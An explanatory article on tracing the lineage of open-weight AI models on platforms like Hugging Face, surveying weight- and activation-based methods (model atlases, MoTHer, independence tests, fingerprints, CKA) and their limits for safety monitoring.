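# Comparing Many Released AI Models to Monitor the Safety of the Open-Weight Ecosystem

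## What is a population of released models, and why compare its members?

The AI model behind a chatbot or image generator consists of a large file of numbers and a short program that uses them. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish the file, so anyone can download the model, run it, alter it and publish the altered version under a new name. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Public platforms now host millions of them, and the largest of these platforms is Hugging Face.

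Population-level comparison means measuring released models against one another instead of testing each alone. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) likens this to biology's move from cataloguing specimens to studying populations. Its proposed uses include settling questions of ownership and finding an existing model that suits a task. People who monitor the ecosystem for safety would use the same data more narrowly, to learn which models descend from which, which variants have lost their safety training, and where capability has risen sharply.

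### How one model becomes many

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Developers usually train a language model first on a large body of text and then on examples of good conduct, which include refusals of harmful requests. Both stages change the same weights, so anyone who has the file can change them again and remove the refusals.

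The Chinese company Alibaba released the model Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Models* page lists it at 28 billion weights, which take up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes each. The descendants described next are invented, but the operations that produce them are common.

A hospital group wants a model that is better at medical questions, so it continues training an existing model on medical dialogues, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change any of the 28 billion weights, though most change very little, and it produces a second complete file of 56 gigabytes.

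Another user has less money and trains an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the adapted layer uses W′ = W + BA. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers. If B is 5,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,000, together they hold 160,000 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. The adapter file is therefore small, but it can't be used without its base model.

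Someone else merges the hospital's model with a derivative of Qwen3.8-27B that a software firm tuned for programming. Merging combines two models into a new one with two parents, in the simplest case by averaging them weight by weight.

The merged file is still too big for a home computer, so a fourth person quantises it. Quantisation stores each weight w as a small whole number q, which is multiplied by a shared scale s to recover the approximate weight, so that w ≈ s × q. With s = 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7 and read back as 0.14. At four bits per weight, the file shrinks from 56 gigabytes to roughly 14. Nearly every stored number has changed, but the model behaves much as before.

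Finally, a start-up sends the merged model thousands of questions and trains a smaller network of its own design on the answers, a process called distillation. The start-up's model has learned indirectly from Qwen3.8-27B, but its file contains no weights copied from Alibaba.

The quantised merge is three generations removed from the original release, and the person who uploaded it may never have heard of the hospital group. Real cases are similar. In late October 2026, the thirty models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, a Chinese base model with 117,000 downloads, and another group's quantised copy of it with 1.38 million. Two further derivatives of the same base had "abliterated" and "UNCENSORED" in their names, both community labels for models whose refusals someone has removed. Four of the thirty had a label of this kind. One was a descendant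 of Qwen3.8-27B with 1.73 million downloads, whose name used more than a dozen hyphenated parts to summarise what its maker had done to it.

Swapping two neurons within a layer, together with their connections, changes a network's weight file but not the function the network computes. Two networks trained separately from scratch have no reason to keep their neurons in the same order, so comparing their files number by number reveals little. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a child mostly keeps its parent's order, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and that the same holds for the child's own children. A given position in the file therefore means roughly the same thing in every member of a family. Algorithms that infer a missing parent from the weights use this regularity.

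### How many models there are, and how few name a parent

When Horwitz and colleagues wrote in 2025, Hugging Face held over 1.5 million models and was gaining more than 100,000 a month. By late October 2026 its counter showed 3,192,960, about twice as many, though monthly growth had slowed. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the platform's summer report, the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, a net gain of about 75,000 a month. AI World (2025) found that the first million models took over 1,000 days from March 2022 and the second million took 335, or about 90,000 a month.

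People no longer upload all of this themselves. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), which summarises the platform's autumn report, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the new repositories in September 2026. (A repository may also hold a dataset or a small application. Hugging Face gained about two million of all kinds in the first ten months of the year.)

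Most of these models go almost unused. According to the summer figures in 华尔街见闻, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories, about 44,000 models, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A monitor who cares about what the public runs could therefore concentrate on those 44,000, which a well-funded laboratory might plausibly handle. Rare misuse is harder to monitor, because one person can do harm with one copy of an obscure model, and download counts don't help to find such cases.

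Counts of descendants are much less reliable than counts of models. In August 2026 Hugging Face attributed 151,448 derivatives to the Qwen family, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, in a passage that Constellation Research quotes. At that pace the family would pass 170,000 by late November, and 凤凰网 does report a figure above 170,000. But Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that same August that its models had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face and Alibaba may define derivatives differently, and neither count comes from a full record of descent, because no such record exists. The base model's developer can't supply one either, since other people make most of the derivatives. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that of 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines, Qwen itself published 54.

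The available record of these models comes from their uploaders. Hugging Face invites each uploader to write a model card, a page that states what the model is, how it was trained and which parent model it started from. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than half of the models had no card (their paper gives "over 50%" in one passage and "over 60%" in another). Fewer than 30% named a parent, fewer than 15% reported an accuracy figure and 8% gave licence details. Some models were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, but uploaders of popular models often leave out the lineage too, and nobody checks the claims on the cards. These gaps also affect analyses such as *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, which relies mainly on Hugging Face's public data for its figures on downloads and derivatives.

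For example, a search for "peacock" returned fewer than 100 results, even though tens of thousands of models have been trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection in which the peacock is one of the classes.

Horwitz and colleagues reject the suggestion that stricter documentation rules could solve the problem with less effort than analyzing weights. They argue that new rules would do nothing for the millions of models already online, and they compare model cards to code comments, which every programmer recommends but few write. Their forecast that compulsory documentation is "doomed to fail" seems too strong, since a platform can refuse an upload that leaves a field blank. The more important weakness for safety is that an uploader with something to hide can enter false information, which only a comparison with the actual parent model would reveal.

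### The model atlas and the model map

Horwitz and colleagues propose organizing released models in a model atlas, which is a directed acyclic graph G = (V, E). Each node v in V is one model at one point in its training. Each arrow (u, v) in E is a change to the weights that turned model u into model v. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, since no model can be its own ancestor.

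Nodes and arrows both carry attributes. A node's attributes are its weights, its traits (measured behaviour such as accuracy or robustness) and its metadata, such as a creation date or licence. An arrow's attributes describe the change, including its type (such as LoRA or quantisation), the data used and the training settings. In the invented family above, an arrow marked "fine-tuning, medical dialogues" runs from Qwen3.8-27B to the hospital's model. Two arrows lead into the merge, and one leads from it to the quantised copy. The start-up's distilled model has no arrow because nobody made it by transforming another model's weights. The paper lists distillation and models with several parents among the relations that charting methods still handle badly.

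From the model cards that name a parent, they drew part of such an atlas, with about 63,000 models in 28 separate clusters and more than 65,000 arrows. A family tree could not show all of these links. If every model had at most one parent, 63,000 models in 28 clusters could have at most 62,972 arrows, so the more than 2,000 extra arrows must come from models with two or more parents, mostly merges. Merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. These figures cover only the documented part of the platform, and people who document their models may well differ from those who do not.

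A model map gives every model a set of coordinates, and the distance between two points represents how differently the two models behave. One way to collect the data for a map is to send every model the same m inputs and record the responses, so that a model f is represented by the list φ(f) = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₘ)). Models with similar lists are placed close together. Sending even 100 inputs to every model on Hugging Face would require about 319 million runs.

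An atlas records how models descend from one another, while a map places them by behaviour, so two models can be close in one and far apart in the other. A model and its "uncensored" child are one arrow apart in the atlas, but may be far apart on a map that uses harmful requests as inputs. Two models from rival companies with no shared ancestor may be close together on the map because both learned from similar text.

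### What a monitor might look for

Lineage is the most basic target. If a base model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, anyone who wants to warn its users needs a list of its descendants, including those whose model cards do not mention the base model. Lineage also provides information about training data, since a model implicitly inherits the training data of its ancestors. Experiments are needed to determine whether it inherits their flaws to the same degree.

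A monitor may also want to find safety-removed variants, which are derivatives whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed. Many are openly labeled as such, as the trending list shows, and a text search will find those. Comparing models would be useful for finding the unlabeled ones.

The remaining target is a capability jump, a rise in what a model can do beyond what its lineage, its size or the recent trend would predict. Detecting one requires a prediction, and an atlas can supply a rough one. Horwitz and colleagues studied 17,500 relatives of the base model Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. They estimated a model's score as the average of its five nearest scored relatives, measuring distance as the number of arrows between two models in the graph. The estimates were off by 3.1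 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that didn't use the graph. A model that scores far above its relatives would therefore deserve a closer look, but a two-point rise would not be evidence of a jump, because it is smaller than the typical error. The result makes it plausible that a model's score can be predicted from those of its relatives, but it leaves open whether this holds for the skills that worry safety researchers, because TruthfulQA doesn't measure dangerous capabilities.

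### Access, fingerprints and watermarks

The comparisons an examiner can make depend on their access to the models. With white-box access, they can inspect the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing an input), as anyone who downloads Qwen3.8-27B can. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer of a commercial chatbot. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify language models, adds a grey-box level in between, where a service reveals limited internal information. Open-weight models offer white-box access by definition, but if a company downloads one, alters it and sells it as an online service under its own brand, outsiders have only black-box access to the altered model.

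Liu and colleagues also separate two kinds of identifying mark that earlier papers often confused. A fingerprint is a property the model already has, such as statistical regularities in its weights or characteristic answers to certain questions, which an examiner compares with the same property in a model that may be related. A watermark is a signal that the owner deliberately adds and later checks with a secret key, such as a nonsense phrase that always gets one particular reply from the model. Some researchers have published this last technique as "fingerprinting" and others as "watermarking".

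A watermark gives firmer proof than a fingerprint in ownership disputes, and the survey describes conclusions from fingerprints as generally probabilistic. But a watermark must be added before release. The owner of a new flagship model can do that, but most of the three million models on Hugging Face come from people who had no reason to. Comparing the existing population therefore has to rely mainly on fingerprints.

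### Why a good lineage test is a poor misuse detector

Designers build fingerprints to survive changes to a model. Liu and colleagues divide these changes into benign ones, which are legitimate adaptations such as fine-tuning or quantisation, and adversarial ones, which are attempts to remove, forge or evade the identifying signal. A good fingerprint still matches after a benign change. A user who strips the refusals from a model and openly names the base is not trying to evade identification, so the adversarial category does not cover the act, and a fingerprint that still matches afterwards is working as intended.

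Similarity between weights also doesn't show whether a child model is as safe as its parent. The child's weights are W′ = W + Δ, where W is the parent's weights and Δ is the change. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, is 1 for weights that point in identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. If Δ is 1% the size of W and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity of parent and child is 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.99995. The hospital's medical fine-tune and a version with refusals removed would both get this score if their changes were of this kind. Any sensible threshold would correctly identify both as children of Qwen3.8-27B, but it wouldn't show which of them will explain how to make a weapon.

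A misuse detector has to respond selectively to Δ or to the behaviour Δ causes. If it flagged every change in the weights, it would flag the medical model and all 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models along with the dangerous variants. The table shows the desired result for each kind of test.

| Change to the base model | Lineage test | Safety-removal detector | Capability-jump detector |
|---|---|---|---|
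| Quantisation | match | no alarm | no alarm |
| Medical fine-tuning | match | no alarm, if refusals survive | alarm only if scores exceed the prediction |
| Deliberate removal of refusals | match | alarm | no alarm, unless scores also rise |
| Distillation into a new network | no copied weights to match; traces in the outputs at most | alarm only if the new model lacks refusals | alarm if scores exceed the prediction for its size |

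The result of one test can still be useful in another. An examiner isolates Δ by subtracting the parent's weights, so the examiner must know which model is the parent. Recovering lineage is therefore a first step towards detecting a dangerous change, but evidence that a method recovers lineage well is not evidence that it can detect such a change.

### Measuring how often a test is wrong

The experiments repeatedly use four measures. Suppose a lineage test examines 1,000 pairs of models, 100 of which are related, and reports 120 matches, 90 of them correct.

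- Precision is the share of reported matches that are right: 90 of 120, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of truly related pairs that the test finds: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly reports: 30 of 900, or 3.3%.
- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, sums up all thresholds in one number: an AUC of 0.95 means that a random related pair outscores a random unrelated pair 95 times in 100. Coin-tossing gets 0.5.

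For a safety-removal detector the same definitions apply with "harmful variant" in place of "related pair" and "harmless model" in place of "unrelated pair".

Precision depends heavily on how rare related pairs are, so a test set of 1,000 pairs can make a method look more precise than it would be in practice. The 3,192,960 models on Hugging Face form about 5.1 trillion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, far lower than the one in the example, would report about five billion false matches if run on every pair.

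## Can a model's parents be read from its weights?

An examiner can compare two models' weight files without running either model or trusting anything the uploaders wrote. This is useful because written records are easily lost. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm. In tests on models of known descent, researchers can now tell almost without error whether two models of the same architecture share an ancestor. They are less reliable at telling parent from child, and their experiments cover hundreds of models rather than millions.

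### Why a child stays close to its parent

Before training, the weights in a layer are random numbers centred on zero. Two such random vectors of n weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n in size, or 0.0002 for a layer with 25 million weights, so they are almost perpendicular. The distance between them is then about 1.4 times the length of either one. Training changes both vectors a great deal but does not bring them closer together, even if the two models train on the same data. A fine-tuned child starts from its parent's finished weights and usually takes comparatively few, small steps. If the total change is 1% of the parent vector's length, the child is about 140 times closer to its parent than an unrelated model would be.

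Measurements on real models show a similar gap. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between Meta's Llama 2 7B and its own chat version, but 0.089 between Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, a separately trained model with the same architecture.

Reordering a model's hidden units (the neurons within a layer) makes weight comparisons unreliable because it changes the weight file but not the function the model computes. Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden units h₁ = σ(3x) and h₂ = σ(−x), where σ is a fixed function, and the output 2h₁ + 5h₂. Its weights are (3, −1, 2, 5). Swapping the two units changes the list to (−1, 3, 5, 2). The output becomes 5h₂ + 2h₁, which is the same for every x, but the cosine similarity of the two lists is only 0.36. Each of Llama 2 7B's 32 blocks has 11,008 such hidden units, which can be put in any order without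 changing the function.

Fine-tuning keeps the parent's units in the same order, so reordering rarely matters within a family. But anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the units, and several of the methods below account for this.

### Building a family tree from distances

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind the model atlas, used weight distances to reconstruct whole model families. Its method, MoTHer, takes undocumented models with the same architecture and arranges them into one or more trees, each with a base model at its root.

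It begins by measuring the distance between every pair of models. For models u and v with L layers, the distance is

d(u, v) = (1/L) × Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖,

the ordinary straight-line distance between their weights in each layer, averaged over the layers. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of arrows separating two models in the true tree.

Models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters are better compared by the rank of the difference between their weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in which that difference acts. With adapters of rank 16, a parent and child differ by at most rank 16 in each layer, while two children of the same parent can differ by rank 32. On one set of adapted models, this measure was 100% accurate, compared with 78% for the ordinary distance.

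MoTHer then sorts the models into families by hierarchical clustering, which keeps joining the closest groups until a chosen number remains. Architecture alone would not separate the families, because unrelated image models such as DINO, MAE and CLIP use the same architecture. The clustering made no mistakes on the main test sets, but the researchers supplied the number of families in advance, which nobody could do for Hugging Face.

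Distance is symmetric, so it can't show which of two models came first. For the direction of the arrows, MoTHer uses the prevalence of extreme values among the weights, which it measures by kurtosis:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where w is a weight, μ is the layer's mean weight and E is the average over the layer. MoTHer adds up the values for the layers. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few very large weights push the figure up. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises while a model learns from broad data and falls while fine-tuning specialises it. They suggest that broad data require a wider range of weight values, but they offer this only as an intuition. In a family of fine-tuned models, the parent should therefore have a higher score than the child.

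The last step combines distance and direction. It gives every possible arrow a value equal to the distance between its two models, plus a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance if the arrow runs from a lower kurtosis score to a higher one. A standard algorithm then finds the minimum directed spanning tree. This tree connects all the models to one root, gives every other model exactly one parent, and has the lowest possible total value.

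In an invented example with three models, the distances are 2 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4 between A and C, so the average is 3 and the penalty is 0.9. The kurtosis scores are 9 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C.

| Arrow | Distance | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B → A | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| B → C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C → B | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| A → C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C → A | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

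The tree with the lowest total is A → B → C, at 5. A tree with B as the parent of both others totals 5.9, and one with A as the parent of both totals 6. Without the penalties, three trees would tie at 5: A → B → C, C → B → A, and the one with B at the root. The algorithm therefore uses the distances to decide which models are linked and the kurtosis scores to decide which model in each link is the parent. If B had the highest score by accident, the tree with B at the root would total 5 and the algorithm would choose it. Clustering would already have put a fourth model at a distance of 40 from the other three into a separate family.

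The main experiments used four collections of 105 image models, each with five families. An arrow counted as correct only if both the link and its direction were right. Accuracy was 100% for adapters of varying rank, 96% for adapters of equal rank and 94% for full fine-tuning, where the errors were in direction. For the collection closest to a real platform, which mixed adapters with full fine-tuning, the paper reports 83% in its table and 90% in its text. Accuracy was 79% on a deeper family of 121 models over five generations. In a separate test, quantising half of the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

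MoTHer also recovered all but one of the links among five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It labelled version 1.4 a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings. The researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule for these models, because each new version had continued the broad training instead of specialising. Anyone using the method therefore needs to know which kind of training each model had. The researchers consider this reasonable, since people can generally tell a general-purpose model from a specialised one. The distinction may be less clear for language models, whose developers sometimes continue training on hundreds of billions of words of code or mathematics, and the paper tested only image models.

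When the weights leave a model's parentage in doubt, the habits of people who train models can help. In the atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues define a hub as a set of siblings that have no children, and they find that 79% of models belong to one. They use hubs to infer missing metadata. For example, if most models in a hub have the same licence, a model with no listed licence probably has it too. They also find that makers of image classifiers almost always fine-tune all the weights, while makers of newer image generators overwhelmingly use adapters, which would help an examiner choose which distance to try first. Upload dates could help identify which of two models is the parent, since a parent is always made before its child, although it may be uploaded later. These patterns support reasonable guesses for filling in a map, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular model than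 its weights are.

### Testing whether two models are independent

MoTHer always returns a tree and gives no probability that a given link is false. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides such a probability for pairs of models. The null hypothesis, which the test can reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. Only the starting weights are treated as random, so two models with separate random starts are independent even if they learned from identical data or one learned from the other's outputs.

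The test relies on the order of hidden units being arbitrary. Standard training draws the starting weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution and then treats the units alike, so it was just as likely to produce the finished model with its units shuffled. An examiner makes 99 shuffled copies of the first model, measures how similar the original and each copy are to the second model, and ranks the original among the copies.

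If the models are independent, the original order is no more related to the second model than a shuffled order is, so the original is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. If one model descends from the other, their units correspond one to one, so the original should rank first. Leaving ties aside, the p-value is (1 + k)/100, where k is the number of shuffled copies that are more similar to the second model than the original is. With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

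This calculation needs no assumptions about how the second model was made, so a developer who tests a stranger's model knows the risk of a false accusation in advance. The test offers no similar guarantee against missing a real descendant, and it will usually miss a copied model if the uploader has reordered its units.

A p-value of 0.01 is far too weak for a platform with trillions of model pairs, and getting a smaller one requires more shuffles, which take more computing time. Zhu and colleagues avoid the extra shuffles by matching each hidden unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other, using no unit twice. They then check whether unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. For independent models the matching is random, so a standard formula gives the p-value directly. The test combines the separate p-values from each layer, so weak evidence adds up quickly.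 If each of 32 layers gave only p = 0.1, the combined value would be about one in 60 million.

Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs, mostly with p-values too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). The related models included Llemma, which was built by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The tests also distinguished models with similar names, correctly linking Vicuna 1.5 to Llama 2 but not Vicuna 1.1. Comparing outputs was less reliable. Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the original Llama, which was trained independently, than to those of Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2.

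To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and data order. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many tests. They also found, using the weight test, that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2 70B. Two other 70-billion-parameter models gave p-values above 0.5.

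A second test handles changed architectures by relying on a feature of most current language models. Each block contains two matrices, called "gate" and "up", whose outputs the model multiplies together unit by unit. Reordering the rows of the two matrices differently will almost certainly change what the model computes. The examiner runs some text through both models, matches their gate units, separately matches their up units, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If gate units 1, 2 and 3 in one model match units 3, 1 and 2 in the other, and the up units do the same, the models are probably related, whatever the order. If the models are unrelated, the two matchings are random and disagree.

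The second test also works on layers of different widths. For a model without a gate matrix, such as GPT-2, the examiner first trains a small gated network to imitate one of the model's layers and then tests the imitation. There is no proof that the result is a true p-value, but it behaved like one across the 141 independent pairs and was practically zero for every related pair.

The test can also compare individual blocks. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (cutting parts out of) Llama 3.1 8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. It also indicated that Meta had kept hidden units from throughout each layer rather than from a single stretch.

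Neither test identifies which model is the parent. A low p-value is equally compatible with a parent and child, two siblings, or more distant relatives, so the tests can confirm that a model belongs to a family but can't determine its place in the family tree.

### Signatures that don't depend on the order of units

An older approach uses a quantity that stays the same under reordering. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that the direction of a model's weight vector remains stable after pretraining, the long first stage of training. Its conference version reports negligible changes from continued pretraining, instruction training and training on human feedback. Because reordering changes this direction, HuRef compares products of weight matrices in which the reordering cancels out. Zhu and colleagues later found other ways to disguise a model's weights that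 defeat HuRef. A successor, *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), matches up the weight matrices before comparing them, and it classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models without error.

Thakur and Khoury extended the idea of matrix products. In most modern language models, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The matrix W_in maps the input to the block's hidden units, and W_out maps the hidden units to the correction. Reordering the hidden units with a permutation matrix P changes W_in to PW_in and W_out to W_outPᵀ, but the product M = W_outW_in stays the same because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

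In trained models of this type, the product M has an unusually strong component along the identity matrix, even when the models are unrelated. A score based on this component alone did slightly worse than chance at detecting ancestry, with an AUC of 0.417. The method therefore subtracts the average of the diagonal entries from each diagonal entry, which leaves the "centered residual signature". For example, if M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), the average is −2, and the signature has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of corresponding blocks, so it should be near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

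Thakur and Khoury compared seven methods on 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of GPT-2-style language models.

| Method | What it compares | AUC, small networks | AUC, GPT-2-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered residual signature | matrix products without the common part | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight cosine | weights, position by position | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aligned Frobenius distance | weights, after matching the blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
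| Singular-value distance | singular values of the weight matrices | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| SVCCA | activations | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CKA | activations | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| IPGuard | behaviour near decision boundaries | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Plain weight cosine did as well as the new method here, so the simplest comparison may be enough for models that nobody has tried to disguise. But when the researchers shuffled the hidden units of public models with seven or eight billion weights, weight cosine lost more than 93% of its signal, while the signature score changed by less than one ten-millionth. The perfect scores come from an easy and rather small test. The GPT-2-style models had only about 30 million weights each, and the 45 pairs came from three base models.

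Among public relatives of Llama 2 7B, the chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna scored 0.996, and Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less. The gap is wide, but the method estimates its error rate from unrelated models, and with only seven of them the formal p-value can't be lower than 1/8. Zhu and colleagues instead derive the error rate from the way training works.

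### Why singular values fail in one study and work in another

Singular-value distance was the weakest weight-based method in that comparison, but *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports good results with "spectral fingerprints" based on singular values. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Reordering the hidden units does not change these values.

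The distance that scored 0.73 compares the singular values of two models' matrices. Chen and colleagues' main score, Trace, instead reduces each matrix to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it measures how large the weights are overall. For each of seven types of matrix, the method lists this number layer by layer and calculates how closely two models' lists rise and fall together. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches the shorter list.

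They also mean different things by "unrelated". Most of Thakur and Khoury's unrelated GPT-2-style models shared an architecture, data and training recipe, and differed only in their random starting weights. The training recipe probably strongly affects the singular values, and if so, these models would look much alike. Some of the true descendants had lost up to 70% of their weights to pruning, which could make them look less like their parents than an unrelated model does. In all 27 of Chen and colleagues' unrelated pairs, the two models came from different developers, whose recipes differ. Neither paper discusses the other, so this explanation is untested. Running Trace on two models that differ only in their random starting weights, like the pair Zhu and colleagues trained, would test it.

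Chen and colleagues' results fit the explanation. Trace averaged 0.311 for models from different developers and 0.650 for models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For models with a common base, it was at least 0.997. Models of different sizes usually start from separate random weights, so their higher scores probably reflect a common recipe. AWM scores most of these pairs as low as unrelated models, which is correct for a test of inherited weights, though Chen and colleagues consider it a weakness. AWM gave a high score to only one of the ten pairs, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, which suggests that Mistral reused weights from the smaller model.

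Trace may still be useful for guessing which company made an anonymous model. It separated same-series pairs from unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.85, but there were only ten same-series pairs. The paper's total of more than 110 pairs counts each pair twice, the second time with a little random noise added to the weights. That noise cut the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma from 0.617 to 0.029, so the method seems fragile for some families.

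A second score in the same paper, subspace alignment, distinguishes between models with a common base by measuring how far the main directions of each matrix have rotated. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as the researchers increased the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B tenfold. But it also fell to 0.357 when they merely quantised a model to four bits, so a low score does not show that anyone has retrained the model.

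### Too many pairs, too many parents, too many designs

MoTHer's running time grows with the square of the number of models. For 10,000 simulated image models, calculating the distances between all pairs took 35 seconds on a GPU, and clustering took another 4.4 minutes on a CPU. Hugging Face has about 320 times as many models, so it has about 100,000 times as many pairs. At the same rate, the distances would take 41 days and the clustering ten months, and the table of distances would fill about 20 terabytes. Language models would take longer because their layers are much larger. Horwitz and colleagues suggest training a network to compress each model into a short code, but they have not built one.

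Comparing each model only with plausible base models would take far less computing time than comparing every pair. AWM needs up to 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. If that is the time for a single pair, comparing all 5.1 trillion pairs would take one card almost five million years. Comparing every model with ten bases of matching architecture would take about 30 years, or less than four months on 100 cards. The same comparison for the 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads would take one card about five months, not counting download time. This would assign models to families, and a method like MoTHer could then work out the tree within each family.

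Merged models are harder to trace because a spanning tree gives every model exactly one parent. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen averaged pairs of unrelated image models, fine-tuned the results, and correctly identified both parents every time by cosine similarity. One merged model had a similarity of 0.976 to one parent and 0.192 to the other, even though both had contributed equally. If the parents' weights are perpendicular, the squares of the two similarities should add up to about 1, as they do here (0.99). The parent with the larger weights gets the higher similarity, so a low similarity doesn't mean that a parent contributed little.

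On real platforms, people mostly merge models that share a base, as the invented hospital and programming models do. The merged model then has a cosine similarity of nearly 1 to both parents and to many of their siblings. An examiner would have to subtract the base model from each and compare only the changes. Thakur and Khoury found that their score rises steadily with the share of a model that comes from a given ancestor, but the score does not show which blocks the model inherited.

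Most of these methods don't work when the architecture has changed. MoTHer needs identical architectures, and centered residual signatures need the same number of blocks and the same width. The second test of Zhu and colleagues works on pruned models, but it must compare every block in one model with every block in the other, which meant 896 comparisons for the two Llama models. If a model learned from another model's outputs, none of the methods can detect that teacher. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. Its Qwen parent can be identified from its weights, but DeepSeek-R1 can't, because none of the weights were copied from DeepSeek-R1.

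## What do a model's internal activations reveal about its origin?

A language model's activations are lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer. In Llama 2 7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Activations depend on the text as well as the weights, so an examiner comparing two models has to run both on the same texts. The comparison can work even if the models' weight matrices have different shapes. The main difficulty is that two models may have similar activations either because one descends from the other or because both learned to process the same language.

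### Comparing activations without matching coordinates

The positions in a list of activations (its coordinates) correspond between models in the same family but not between separately trained models, as with positions in a weight file. One model may store a distinction in a single coordinate while another spreads it over many, and the lists may differ in length.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing how each model relates the texts to one another. The examiner puts the first model's activations in a matrix X, with one row per text, and the second model's in a matrix Y, and subtracts the mean from each column. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the dot products between every pair of texts i and j. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

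CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

It runs from 0 to 1. Here are three invented models reading four texts:

| Text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, English | (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 1 |
| Rude, English | (1, −1) | (−2, −2) | 1 |
| Polite, French | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) | −1 |
| Rude, French | (−1, −1) | (−2, 2) | −1 |

Model B's activations are model A's, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled. Every entry in B's table is four times the matching entry in A's, so their CKA is 1. A coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would not show this relationship, because the dot product of the two models' activations is 0 for every text. Model C's activations depend only on the text's language. The squared entries sum to 32 for A's table and 16 for C's, and the products of matching entries sum to 16, so the CKA of A and C is 16/√(32 × 16), or 0.71.

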